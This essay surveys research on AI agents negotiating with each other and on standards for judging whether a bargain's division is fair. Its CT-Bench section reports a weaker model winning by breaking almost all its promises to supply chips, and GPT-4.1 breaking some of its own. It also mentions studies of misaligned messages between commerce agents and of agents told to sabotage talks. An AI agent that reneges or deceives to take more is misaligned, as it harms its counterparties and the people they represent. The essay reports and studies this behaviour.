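*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 5,000 games with more than 30 models, in which agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided how to fund public projects. The researchers varied the models' ability, the number of agents (up to ten) and how strongly the agents' interests conflicted.

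They measured ability by each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, the system expects it to win this share of the votes:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of the votes and a lead of 200 points to 76%.

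As ability rose, the agents together realised more of the available value, but the stronger agents also extracted more from the weaker ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues place the shift from fair to exploitative play within the range of current frontier models, so people who use agents today could already be losing out to stronger agents. They conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement. In the example above, the move from (30, 30) to (80, 20) raises the total but leaves one agent worse off.

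Calling a division exploitative requires a fair division to compare it with. A Princeton senior thesis of the same name, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), which appears to come from an earlier stage of the project, uses two such baselines. For items and treaties, it uses the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the agents' gains over no deal.

Suppose agents A and B have a camera, a tent and a radio to divide, and get nothing without a deal:

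| | Camera | Tent | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Value to B | 20 | 30 | 50 |

If A takes the camera and B takes the rest, they gain 60 and 80 points, and the product is 4,800. If A also gets the tent, they gain 90 and 50, and the product falls to 4,500. No division has a higher product than 4,800, so the Nash solution gives A only the camera. If A persuades B to give up the tent too, A gains 30 points more than in the Nash solution. The total is 140 in both cases, so a measure of efficiency would not show the difference.

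For public projects, the thesis uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which agents that benefit more from a project pay more of its cost. If a project costs 60 and is worth 80 to A and 40 to B, A pays 40 and B pays 20. An agent that gets the project while paying much less than this is free-riding on the others.

The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in the item and treaty games. In the budgeting game, the agents' main difficulty was coordinating when money was scarce. The later conference paper describes treaty bargaining as the game that stays most stable when agents differ in ability. These accounts of the treaty game are hard to reconcile, so the differences between games are less certain than the overall trend.

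Giving a model a larger budget of reasoning tokens (text it writes to work through a problem before it answers) did not consistently improve its bargaining results, so it was not a reliable substitute for using a better model. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that when competition is intense, results no longer consistently rise or fall as ability increases.

LMArena ratings reflect how much people like a model's answers, and can badly underestimate its skill at bargaining. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for the economic results of its negotiations. The trained model extracted more than twice the surplus that much larger frontier models did, including GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting.

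Stronger models may also extract more without singling out weaker ones for deception. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied the emails of twelve models that ran competing simulated businesses. More capable models did not disproportionately send misaligned messages to less capable ones, and a model's capability rank barely correlated (−0.07) with how often it sent such messages. With only twelve models, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The study measured messages rather than how the agents divided their gains, so its findings are compatible with Zhang, Chen and colleagues' result.

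Some benchmarks avoid having to match models with each other by giving them all the same simulated opponents. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a buyer that accepts every supplier's opening quote keeps half of the bargaining range, the gap between the highest and lowest prices in play. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of it and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. The choice of model affected results about four times as much as the supplier's bargaining style. Because a price only divides the surplus between buyer and supplier, these scores measure how much of it a model takes, without showing whether the model adds to the total.

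### Efficient deals and even deals

Agents have to negotiate over more than the price to create value. Suppose fast delivery is worth $8 to a buyer and costs the seller $3. Including it in the contract adds $5 to their combined gain, and the price determines how they split the $5.

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 negotiations. Buyers and sellers negotiate online purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Each contract covers the price and terms such as delivery speed or lease length. Each side's preferences are private.

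The researchers divide each side's gain by the largest surplus that any contract could create. The buyer's result, *r*, and the seller's, *s*, can't add up to more than 1, and they reach 1 only when the deal creates that full surplus. The researchers count a deal as efficient if *r* + *s* is within 0.05 of 1. An efficient deal also counts as even if *r* × *s* is at least 0.20.

The product rule is fairly lenient. In a perfectly efficient deal, *s* is 1 − *r*, so the condition becomes *r*(1 − *r*) ≥ 0.20, which holds for *r* between 0.28 and 0.72. A deal that gives one side 72% of the surplus and the other 28% barely counts as even, although its G is 0.22.

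| Model | Efficient deals | Efficient and even deals | Efficient deals that were also even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.2% | 8.5% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.5% | 8.1% | 56% |

Claude reached efficient deals more often than any other model tested, but most of them were lopsided. GPT-5.4 reached fewer efficient deals, but a larger share of them were even. The difference in efficiency could be chance, since Claude reached roughly 31 efficient deals and GPT-5.4 roughly 22. It is clearer that few deals were both efficient and even, at most 8.9% for any model.

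Some of the inefficiency may come from agents choosing the wrong partner. In 120 of the 160 tasks, the market has several buyers, several sellers or both, and Liu and colleagues calculate the maximum surplus from the best possible pair. Two badly matched agents can therefore fall short of the maximum even if they agree on ideal terms. On average, the models' deals realised between 57% of the maximum (InternVL3-38B, a smaller open-weight model) and 67% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview).

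AgenticPay used the same model for buyers and sellers, so something other than a gap in ability must have made its deals lopsided.

### Role, patience and the opening offer

The supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate* separates several possible causes, using 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargains with a seller over how many units to order and how much to pay in total.

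More capable models achieved larger gains here too. Before any penalty for delay, the companies' most capable models realised 98.9% of the best possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for the least capable tier. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

A model's maker predicted how the surplus was split better than its ability did. In self-play, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Self-play can't show whether Qwen's 70% comes from good buying or poor selling. But the most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models, so poor selling is at least part of the explanation. Google's Gemini kept 48% as a seller in such matches and 67% as a buyer.

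Between models from the same company, the more capable one got the larger share. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2% when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer. This advantage was unreliable between models from different companies. Swapping which company's model was the seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as swapping the roles of a stronger and a weaker model from the same company.

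The agents' patience had a much larger effect. Each agent's instructions gave a discount factor, the fraction of a payoff's value that remains when the deal comes one round later. The economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers explains why patience matters.

Suppose A and B take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1, and their discount factors are *a* and *b*. Let *x* be the share A keeps when A proposes and *y* the share B keeps when B proposes. A has to offer B as much as B would get by refusing and proposing in the next round, which is worth *by* to B now. So 1 − *x* = *by*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *ax*. Solving the two equations gives:

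*x* = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*)

| A's discount factor | B's discount factor | A's share when A opens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% |

The two agents are equally clever in all of these rows. B gets less in the second row only because it loses more by waiting.

Patience had a similarly strong influence in the supply-chain game, which is more complicated because the buyer has private information. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experimental design could explain, though that percentage depends partly on how widely the researchers varied patience compared with the other factors. Even so, a company could gain more by changing the patience value in its agent's instructions than by buying a better model, and that value doesn't have to match the company's real cost of waiting.

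However, both agents in the study knew both discount factors. An agent told that its opponent loses little by waiting has a reason to concede. If the discount factors were secret, or if an agent suspected its opponent of bluffing, the effect might be much smaller.

Opening offers also influence the split. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, the most successful approach was to open with an extreme offer and then concede slowly. This worked as a form of price discrimination, getting different prices from people with different limits.

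Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 but doesn't know whether the seller needs at least $30 or at least $70. If the buyer opens at $35 and raises its offer slowly, it might buy from a seller with the $30 limit at $35 and from one with the $70 limit at $75, for gains of $65 and $25. If it opens at $75, either seller accepts and the buyer gains $25. The slow approach fails if a seller with the lower limit pretends to have the higher one and holds out.

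The models chose their own opening offers, so the tournament can't prove that the offers caused the better results. However, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) also suggests that opening offers affect results. In its controlled negotiations over several issues, opening offers and a tendency to accommodate the other side shaped the outcome more than planning over several turns did. The agents could usually state what the other side wanted, but they did not reliably use that knowledge to trade one concession for another.

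The items in a test can also make a gap in ability look larger or smaller. Bergemann and colleagues found that stronger models took a similar share of the surplus at every price level, while weaker models did well only on expensive items. Expensive items tended to have a wider gap between the buyer's and seller's limits, which left more room for mistakes. A test with only expensive items would make the models look more alike.

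### A weaker model that won by breaking its promises

Some unequal results come from what agents do after they finish bargaining. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with each of two other models in CT-Bench, the game in which two players need each other's coloured chips to cross a board. They used the 20 boards on which neither player can finish alone, so neither had a stronger starting position. Each pair played every board twice under each kind of contract and twice without one, swapping roles between the two games.

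These are the average scores without a contract and with a coded tile contract, which makes the software transfer the promised chips automatically:

| Red (opens) and Blue | No contract: Red, Blue | Coded tile contract: Red, Blue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5, 60.5 | 60.0, 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0, 70.5 | 60.8, 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0, 8.0 | 54.0, 47.2 |
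| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5, 3.2 | 65.2, 48.5 |

When Qwen-3-30B opened without a contract, it averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2, giving Qwen 94% of the combined score. Wyse and colleagues treat Qwen as the weaker of the two models, so an evaluator who looked only at its share would overestimate its negotiating ability.

This happened because GPT-4.1 usually kept its promises to supply a chip (34 of 43) and Qwen rarely did (6 of 102). Qwen used GPT-4.1's chips to reach the goal and then stopped helping. A player that accepts two chips and gives none back finishes with 80 points instead of the usual 70, while its partner is stranded and gets nothing.

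The same habit was useless when GPT-4.1 opened. Qwen then rejected GPT-4.1's trades and broke all 31 promises it made. GPT-4.1 never finished, and Qwen seldom did. GPT-4.1 also kept only 6 of its 22 promises in these games, compared with more than 70% in its other pairings. It may have been responding to a partner that never kept its promises, though the totals don't show which model broke a promise first.

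Qwen beat GPT-4.1 without a contract, but it scored more with a coded one, averaging 56 points across both roles compared with about 30. Enforcement prevented Qwen from cheating and gave GPT-4.1 a reason to keep dealing with it, and their combined score roughly doubled when Qwen opened. Points contracts, which reward a player for its partner's success but don't supply chips, left GPT-4.1 with less than 4 points in either role.

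Haiku 4.5 kept all its promises to GPT-4.1, which kept between 70% and 78% of its own. GPT-4.1 scored 7 to 9 points more than Haiku in both roles. Each broken promise saved GPT-4.1 a chip worth 5 points, so the 12 it broke as Red saved it about 3 points a game. Broken promises therefore probably also account for at least part of GPT-4.1's lead over an equally capable partner. With the coded contract, the lead almost disappeared.

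Each of these averages comes from only 20 games, so small differences mean little, but the drop in GPT-4.1's score against Qwen is far too large to be chance. To tell this kind of win from a skilful one, an evaluator needs the rate of broken promises and the combined score. Qwen took 94% of the points, but the two players earned only 55 between them when they could have earned 140.

### Trials with real goods

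Anthropic's office market, in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings, had four parallel runs. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, so the comparison between models came from runs whose deals nobody carried out. Nobody knew which run was real until after the survey.

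When the same item sold more than once, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for it on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Someone who sold one item and bought another would therefore have been roughly $5 worse off with Haiku, and the average price was only about $20. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents.

The price differences are evidence that Opus agents gained at the other side's expense, but the extra deals are harder to interpret. Opus agents may have found trades that would not otherwise have happened, or they may have reached popular items before Haiku agents did. Separating these explanations would require knowing how much each item was worth to everyone who wanted it.

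Tougher instructions made no clear difference. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less when buying, and their higher selling prices came almost entirely from higher asking prices. This need not conflict with the strong effect of patience in the supply-chain study, because asking an agent to bargain aggressively gives the other agent no information about how long its opponent can wait.

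The better prices did not clearly make customers happier. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor of its later market for real books dozens of times, with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. But better bargaining could not fix the market's main shortcoming, which was that the agents knew too little about what the people they represented liked to read.

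## When an unequal agreement is unfair, and which other measures help

Judging an agreement unfair requires a standard for what the agents should have received. In Anthropic's office market, we can tell from the prices that people with the weaker model did worse, but not what a fair price would have been. Economists have proposed several standards for dividing the gains from a bargain, and an agreement can meet one while badly failing another.

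### Five standards for one bargain

Suppose agents A and B get nothing without a deal, and the best available deals lie on a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 50). Each extra point for B means two fewer for A, and the agents cannot transfer points to each other.

The simplest standard is equal payoffs. A second is equal gains over no deal, which the economist Ehud Kalai analysed in 1977. Nash proposed the agreement with the highest product of gains. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a solution that gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. An evaluator could also prefer the agreement with the largest total payoff.

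| Standard | Division (A, B) | Total | G | Division if A gets 20 without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | (100, 0) | 100 | 0.50 | (100, 0) |
| Nash | (50, 25) | 75 | 0.17 | (60, 20) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (50, 25) | 75 | 0.17 | (60, 20) |
| Equal gains | (33.3, 33.3) | 66.7 | 0 | (46.7, 26.7) |
| Equal payoffs | (33.3, 33.3) | 66.7 | 0 | (33.3, 33.3) |

If neither agent has a fallback and A gets *x*, B gets 50 − *x*/2. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their payoffs, *x*(50 − *x*/2), which is highest at *x* = 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Half of each maximum is (50, 25), which lies on the line, so no larger fraction is possible.

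The two solutions agree because the line is straight and runs from A's best result, where B gains nothing, to B's best result, where A gains nothing. If we measure each payoff as a fraction of that agent's maximum, the line runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the agents are in identical positions. Both solutions then give the agents equal payoffs on this scale. Since neither solution depends on the units, both give each agent half of its maximum.

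Here, the winner-takes-all outcome has the largest total, so an evaluator who judged agents only by the total would rate it highest. If the two agents gain equally, their total is a third smaller.

These conflicts don't arise in an ordinary price negotiation. If the buyer and seller both count their gains in dollars, the possible outcomes might run, for example, from (100, 0) to (0, 100). Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and equal gains all give (50, 50), and every price produces the same total gain. The choice of standard matters most in games where the parties negotiate over several issues and can't compensate each other with money.

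### Options that nobody chooses

Suppose a rule now limits A to 60 points. Nash's solution is still (50, 25). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (37.5, 31.25), which gives each agent 62.5% of the most it could get under the new rule.

Nash argued that if A and B would have agreed on (50, 25) with every option open, they should be willing to rule out in advance deals they weren't going to make anyway. The opposing view is that A's claim to 50 points rested partly on how much A could have had, so removing A's best results weakens that claim. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that this controversy over supposedly irrelevant options motivated the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

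Nash's solution can also leave an agent worse off when its options improve. Suppose A and B can choose (0, 100), (75, 75) or (100, 0), or a lottery between them. Nash's solution is (75, 75). If someone adds the package (100, 70), B can do at least as well as before at every level of A's payoff. But Nash's solution moves to the new package, which has the highest product of payoffs, and B's payoff falls from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead uses a lottery that raises each agent's average payoff from 75 to about 77.

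Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, adding options can leave an agent worse off. Lifting the 60-point limit only adds options, yet B's payoff falls from 31.25 to 25. This contradicts *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which lists as an advantage of the solution that better options never leave any agent worse off. The solution does protect an agent whose own options improve while the other agent's maximum stays the same. With equal gains, adding options never leaves any agent worse off.

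Another problem is that Nash's solution favours the negotiator who is less averse to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, a country that wants to join the European Union negotiates the tariff it will charge on European imports. When neither side minds risk, Nash's solution sets the tariff halfway between the two sides' ideal rates. When the candidate country is more averse to risk, the tariff falls to a third of its maximum, which benefits the EU.

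Nash's bargaining solution gives a more cautious negotiator less. This makes sense as a prediction, because a cautious negotiator gives way to avoid losing the deal, but it is harder to defend as a standard of fairness, because people with little to fall back on are often the most cautious. Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a bargaining solution to describe what negotiators will do and using it to advise an arbitrator. Nash wrote of "fair bargains", but he derived his solution from what two rational, equally skilled bargainers should expect.

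A weighted version of the solution allows for unequal bargaining power. If A has 80% of the power, it gives (80, 10) on the line above. With suitable weights it can reproduce any division on that line, so a close fit is evidence about power and not about fairness. The thesis on scaling laws chose the unweighted solution as its fair baseline, which is a reasonable choice when a game gives both sides equal standing.

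### The case for counting inequality as a harm

People dislike unequal outcomes and will pay to avoid them. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, expressed this in a formula for the utility of one person, *i*, in a group of *n*:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − *a* × (sum of others' leads over *i*)/(*n* − 1) − *b* × (sum of *i*'s leads over others)/(*n* − 1)

xᵢ is the person's own payoff, *a* is the weight on being behind and *b* is the weight on being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (*b* ≤ *a*), and that 0 ≤ *b* < 1. With two players and *b* = 0.5, the richer player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the poorer one. At *b* = 1, the richer player would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce the lead, which they consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on *a*.

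The formula can explain why people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. A responder offered a share *s* of the pie gets *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) by accepting and 0 by refusing, so the lowest acceptable share is *a*/(1 + 2*a*). That is a third of the pie for *a* = 1 and 44% for *a* = 4. Fehr and Schmidt think at least some people have an *a* as high as 4.

The same formula leads to the Gini coefficient. Suppose everyone has the same *a* and *b*, and add up the utilities. Every gap between two people counts once for the poorer one, with weight *a*, and once for the richer one, with weight *b*. If D is the sum of the gaps, with each pair counted once, then:

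average utility = mean payoff − (*a* + *b*) × D/(*n*(*n* − 1))

The Gini formula counts each pair twice, so G = 2D/(2*n*² × mean payoff), and D = *n*² × mean payoff × G. Substituting this gives:

average utility = mean payoff × (1 − (*a* + *b*) × *n*/(*n* − 1) × G)

The factor *n*/(*n* − 1) rescales G for small groups. Under these assumptions, the rescaled Gini coefficient multiplied by *a* + *b* is the fraction of the mean payoff that people lose to their dislike of inequality.

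Sen (1976), in *Real National Income*, used a similar formula for whole countries, multiplying mean income by 1 − G to adjust it for inequality. The two formulas match when *a* + *b* = (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.5 for two agents and close to 1 for a large population. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains Sen's figure as the expected value of the lower of two incomes drawn at random. For payoffs of 50 and 25, the lower of two random draws is 50 one time in four and 25 otherwise, which averages 31.25. Sen's formula gives the same result, since 37.5 × (1 − 1/6) = 31.25.

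Here is the average utility for the divisions above, along with a wasteful one, at three levels of dislike for inequality:

| Division | Mean | *a* + *b* = 0.2 | *a* + *b* = 0.5 (Sen) | *a* + *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | 50 | 40 | 25 | −25 |
| (50, 25) | 37.5 | 35 | 31.25 | 18.75 |
| (33.3, 33.3) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| (25, 25) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The best division is (100, 0) when *a* + *b* is below one third and (33.3, 33.3) when it is above. Because the formula is linear, (50, 25) is never the single best division, so anyone who favors that compromise needs a different argument for it.

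The averaging step goes beyond what Fehr and Schmidt did. They designed the formula to predict individual behaviour, and stress that people differ in how much they care about inequality. Their theory also requires people to know the possible payoffs well enough to tell who is ahead. People often can't do this in a market with private price limits, so they can lose money on a bad price without noticing it. That may be why the two models' deals got almost identical fairness ratings in Anthropic's survey.

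### Need, contribution and levelling down

People often accept unequal shares when there is a good reason for them. In *Why People Prefer Unequal Societies* (2017), Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom argue that people object to unfairness, and that laboratory experiments do not separate unfairness from inequality because the participants have done nothing to deserve different amounts. In one experiment they discuss, young children handed out erasers to two boys who had cleaned their room. The children preferred throwing away a leftover eraser to giving one boy more, but when they heard that one of the boys had worked harder, they gave it to him.

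Fehr and Schmidt chose equality as their reference point for much the same reason. Their subjects enter the laboratory as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. Parties to a real bargain may differ in what they contribute, how badly they need the goods and what they could get elsewhere. On the asymmetric boards in CT-Bench, where only Red can finish alone, equal final scores of 70 would give Red nothing for its help.

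An egalitarian can reply that these reasons justify particular differences, not inequality in general. In the mixed runs of Anthropic's market, people were assigned the weaker model at random. They had not contributed less or needed less, so neither reason can justify their worse prices. Outside options may be undeserved too. Red can finish alone only because of how the researchers coloured the board. But Red has no reason to accept less than it could get alone, so even an unearned no-deal payoff limits what the two players can agree on.

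Another objection is that equality can be achieved just by making the better-off worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, then moving from (50, 25) to (25, 25) is an improvement in one respect, even though A loses 25 points and B gains nothing.

Whether levelling down raises a formula's score depends on the formula's weights. With *a* + *b* = 1.5, average utility rises from 18.75 to 25 when A loses 25 points. The average rises in groups of any size whenever *a* + *b* exceeds 1, because the richest agent's loss then lowers it by less than the smaller gaps raise it. Sen's formula never gives a higher score after such a loss. G on its own always falls when the richest agent loses points and stays the richest.

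Egalitarians usually answer that equality is one value among several, so a change can be better in one respect and worse overall. A second, practical defence is that a willingness to destroy value can protect the weaker side. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, someone with *a* = 4 would give up $1 to cut a richer opponent's payoff by $1.25, so the opponent's best response is to make a fairer offer from the start. If the opponent misjudges this willingness, both lose.

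Parfit also described an alternative, the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, destroying A's points is no improvement because it benefits nobody. It favours helping B but does not require equal shares.

Inequality still matters despite these arguments. If the gains from a deal are very unequal, the evaluator should look for an explanation. Differences in need, contribution or no-deal payoffs may justify the division. If the only explanation is that one side had a better model, made the opening offer or knew more about the other side's limits, the division is much harder to defend.

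### What the other measures catch

Evaluators who care most about the worst-off can report the lowest payoff or the product of the payoffs, which is Nash's standard when each payoff is a gain over no deal. A third option is the Atkinson index. To compute it, evaluators find the payoff that, if given to every agent, would produce the same welfare as the actual division. The index is the percentage by which that payoff falls short of the mean.

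The Atkinson index depends on how quickly extra points are assumed to lose their value. If welfare grows with the square root of a payoff, the equivalent payoff, which would give the same total welfare if everyone received it, is the square of the average square root. For (10, 10, 40), the average square root is 4.22, so the equivalent payoff is 17.8. The mean is 20, so the index is 1 − 17.8/20 = 0.11.

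| Payoffs | G | Lowest payoff | Product | Atkinson index (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 30, 30) | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| (10, 10, 40) | 0.33 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.11 |
| (1, 1, 4) | 0.33 | 1 | 4 | 0.11 |

All three divisions have the same Gini coefficient, but their lowest payoffs differ. One agent gets nothing in the first, and the other two divide different amounts in the same proportions. However, the lowest payoff doesn't show how the other agents divided the rest, since it is also 10 for (10, 25, 25).

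The Atkinson index gives more weight to the poorest agent than G does. In the earlier example of (0, 0.4, 0.6), G fell by the same amount whether the top agent gave 0.05 to the middle one or the middle agent gave 0.05 to the bottom one. The Atkinson index falls from 0.340 to 0.335 with the first transfer, but from 0.340 to 0.157 with the second.

Like G, the Atkinson index doesn't change when all the payoffs shrink in proportion, so it doesn't show waste. Reporting the equivalent payoff itself solves this, because it falls from 17.8 for (10, 10, 40) to 1.8 for (1, 1, 4). *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes such figures as means adjusted for inequality. Sen's formula is another example.

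The product of the agents' gains reflects both how large and how even the gains are. It also avoids part of the problem of comparing different agents' utilities. If a change of units doubles all of one agent's gains, the product doubles for every deal, so the ranking of the deals stays the same. The lowest payoff doesn't have this advantage, because a change of units can change which agent appears worst off.

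However, if any agent gains nothing, the product of the gains is zero, so (0, 30, 30) and (0, 0, 60) look equally bad. Losses are a worse problem, because if two agents lose 10 and 5, the product is positive 50. An evaluator should use the product only for deals in which no agent loses, and report other deals separately.

A division is envy-free if no agent would rather have what another agent received. Each agent judges this by its own preferences, so envy-freeness doesn't require comparing utilities between agents. Suppose A values a guitar at 60 points and a lamp at 40, while B values the guitar at 40 and the lamp at 60. If A gets the lamp and B gets the guitar, both have 40 points and G is 0, but each would prefer the other's item. If they swap, both have 60 points and neither envies the other, but G is still 0.

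An envy-free division can also be unequal. In the earlier example, A took the camera and the tent and gained 90 points, while B took the radio and gained 50. B also valued the camera and tent at 50 together, so B had no reason to envy A. But A took more than Nash's solution would give, so an evaluator using that solution would call the division exploitative, while one using envy-freeness would accept it.

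Envy-freeness works best for dividing items that the agents value differently. When agents split money, only an equal division is envy-free, so the measure adds nothing to a check for equality. For a sale, the evaluator first has to decide what it would mean for the buyer to have the seller's side of the deal.

### The measures in two studies

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues measured the lowest payoff and the product of the payoffs, as well as the total, in the six-party negotiation over a sports complex. They added the two measures as a safeguard against five models working together to raise the total at the sixth's expense. For Phi-3.5-mini, one of the weaker models, the total fell during the talks and varied widely, while for a stronger model it rose slightly and was more stable. The two new measures largely followed the total, and the researchers concluded that no single player was dominating.

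The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If five parties go from 70 to 75 points and the sixth goes from 20 to 25, the total, the lowest payoff and the product all rise, but the sixth party stays 50 points behind. The size of the lowest payoff therefore matters, as well as whether it rises. The minimum each party would accept also matters, since 40 points may be enough for one party and too little for another.

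Their other results suggest that someone did regularly lose out. These are the shares of 20 runs in which the final proposal satisfied at least five parties, including the two with a veto, or all six:

| Model | At least five parties | All six parties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90% | 65% |

Qwen2.5-72B made 17 acceptable proposals, and every one left a party below its minimum. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues count 55 acceptable packages in this game, 12 of which satisfy all six parties. García and colleagues counted 77, probably because the original software gives the proposing party 10 points of leeway. On average, 17 random picks from the 55 would include about four that satisfy everyone, and the chance of including none is under 2%.

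These percentages don't show whether the same party lost every time, so the evaluator also needs each party's score. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues report some of these scores for runs in which one party tried to sabotage the talks without an assigned target. With GPT-4o mini, the local labour union finished about 34 points below the group's aggregate score, which is presumably an average per party. With Qwen2.5-72B, the gap was 14 points. The lowest payoff alone would not have identified the union.

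In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) tested nine versions of language models and some simpler programs on dividing items that each side values differently. They treated the choice of which model to send as a game. They estimated how well each model does against the others, then looked for an equilibrium, a mix of models from which nobody would gain by switching. They then compared the models by regret, welfare and envy-freeness.

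Regret is how much more an agent could have earned against the same opponents with the best available alternative. For example, if a model earns 42 points against the equilibrium mix and the best choice earns 50, its regret is 8. Regret can distinguish between agents whose agreements have the same G. An agent that accepts 30% of the gains because its opponent would refuse to give more has little regret, while an agent that accepts 30% when it could have had half has much more.

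OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o balanced welfare and fairness best and were the hardest to exploit. The rigid "Tough" strategy exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced obvious mistakes. The ranking is out of date because all of these companies have since released much stronger models. Testing with a rigid opponent is still useful, because a model that divides items fairly with reasonable partners may give far too much to a stubborn one.

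### When agents hold different standards

Two agents can each aim for a fair division and still fail to agree. In the bargain where A can get at most 60 points, if A insists on Nash's solution, (50, 25), and B insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, (37.5, 31.25), both end with nothing. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence (2022)* warns of this clash and notes that it can happen even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent.

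Stastny and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simple agents that learn by trial and error. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 points and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Standard that favours it | G |
|---|---|---|---|
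| Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | Largest total | 0.30 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | Highest minimum | 0 |
| A shared coin toss decides | 3, 1.5 on average | Highest product | 0.17 |
| They choose differently | 0, 0 | None | 0/0 |

The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In games like Bach or Stravinsky, results were slightly worse when the agents had the same standard and much worse when they had different ones. Self-play would not have revealed this, because agents that trained together had already settled on the same outcome.

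In a coin-collecting game, one type of agent cooperated by default and punished partners that took more than they should. It also mistook some of its partner's moves for cheating and punished them, even though the partner was following a different impartial standard of fairness.

Stastny and colleagues scored each outcome by several standards instead of choosing one. For each standard, they calculated the outcome's gain over no deal as a fraction of the largest possible gain, and they used the highest fraction as the score. In the original bargain between A and B, (20, 20) achieves 40% of the best total, 32% of the best product and 60% of the best minimum, so it scores 0.6. Its G is 0, which does not reflect the waste. The method depends on a good choice of standards, however, because (100, 0) gets a perfect score if the total is included.

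To remedy this, the researchers gave each agent a list of several acceptable standards. When an agent detects that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again from its own list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits nothing on that list. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

Some demands don't deserve this flexibility, because an agent can refuse them without rejecting a reasonable idea of fairness. If the two possible agreements are (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player may prefer (1, 11), but no impartial standard supports it, because the total is lower, the division is more unequal and the worse-off player gets less.

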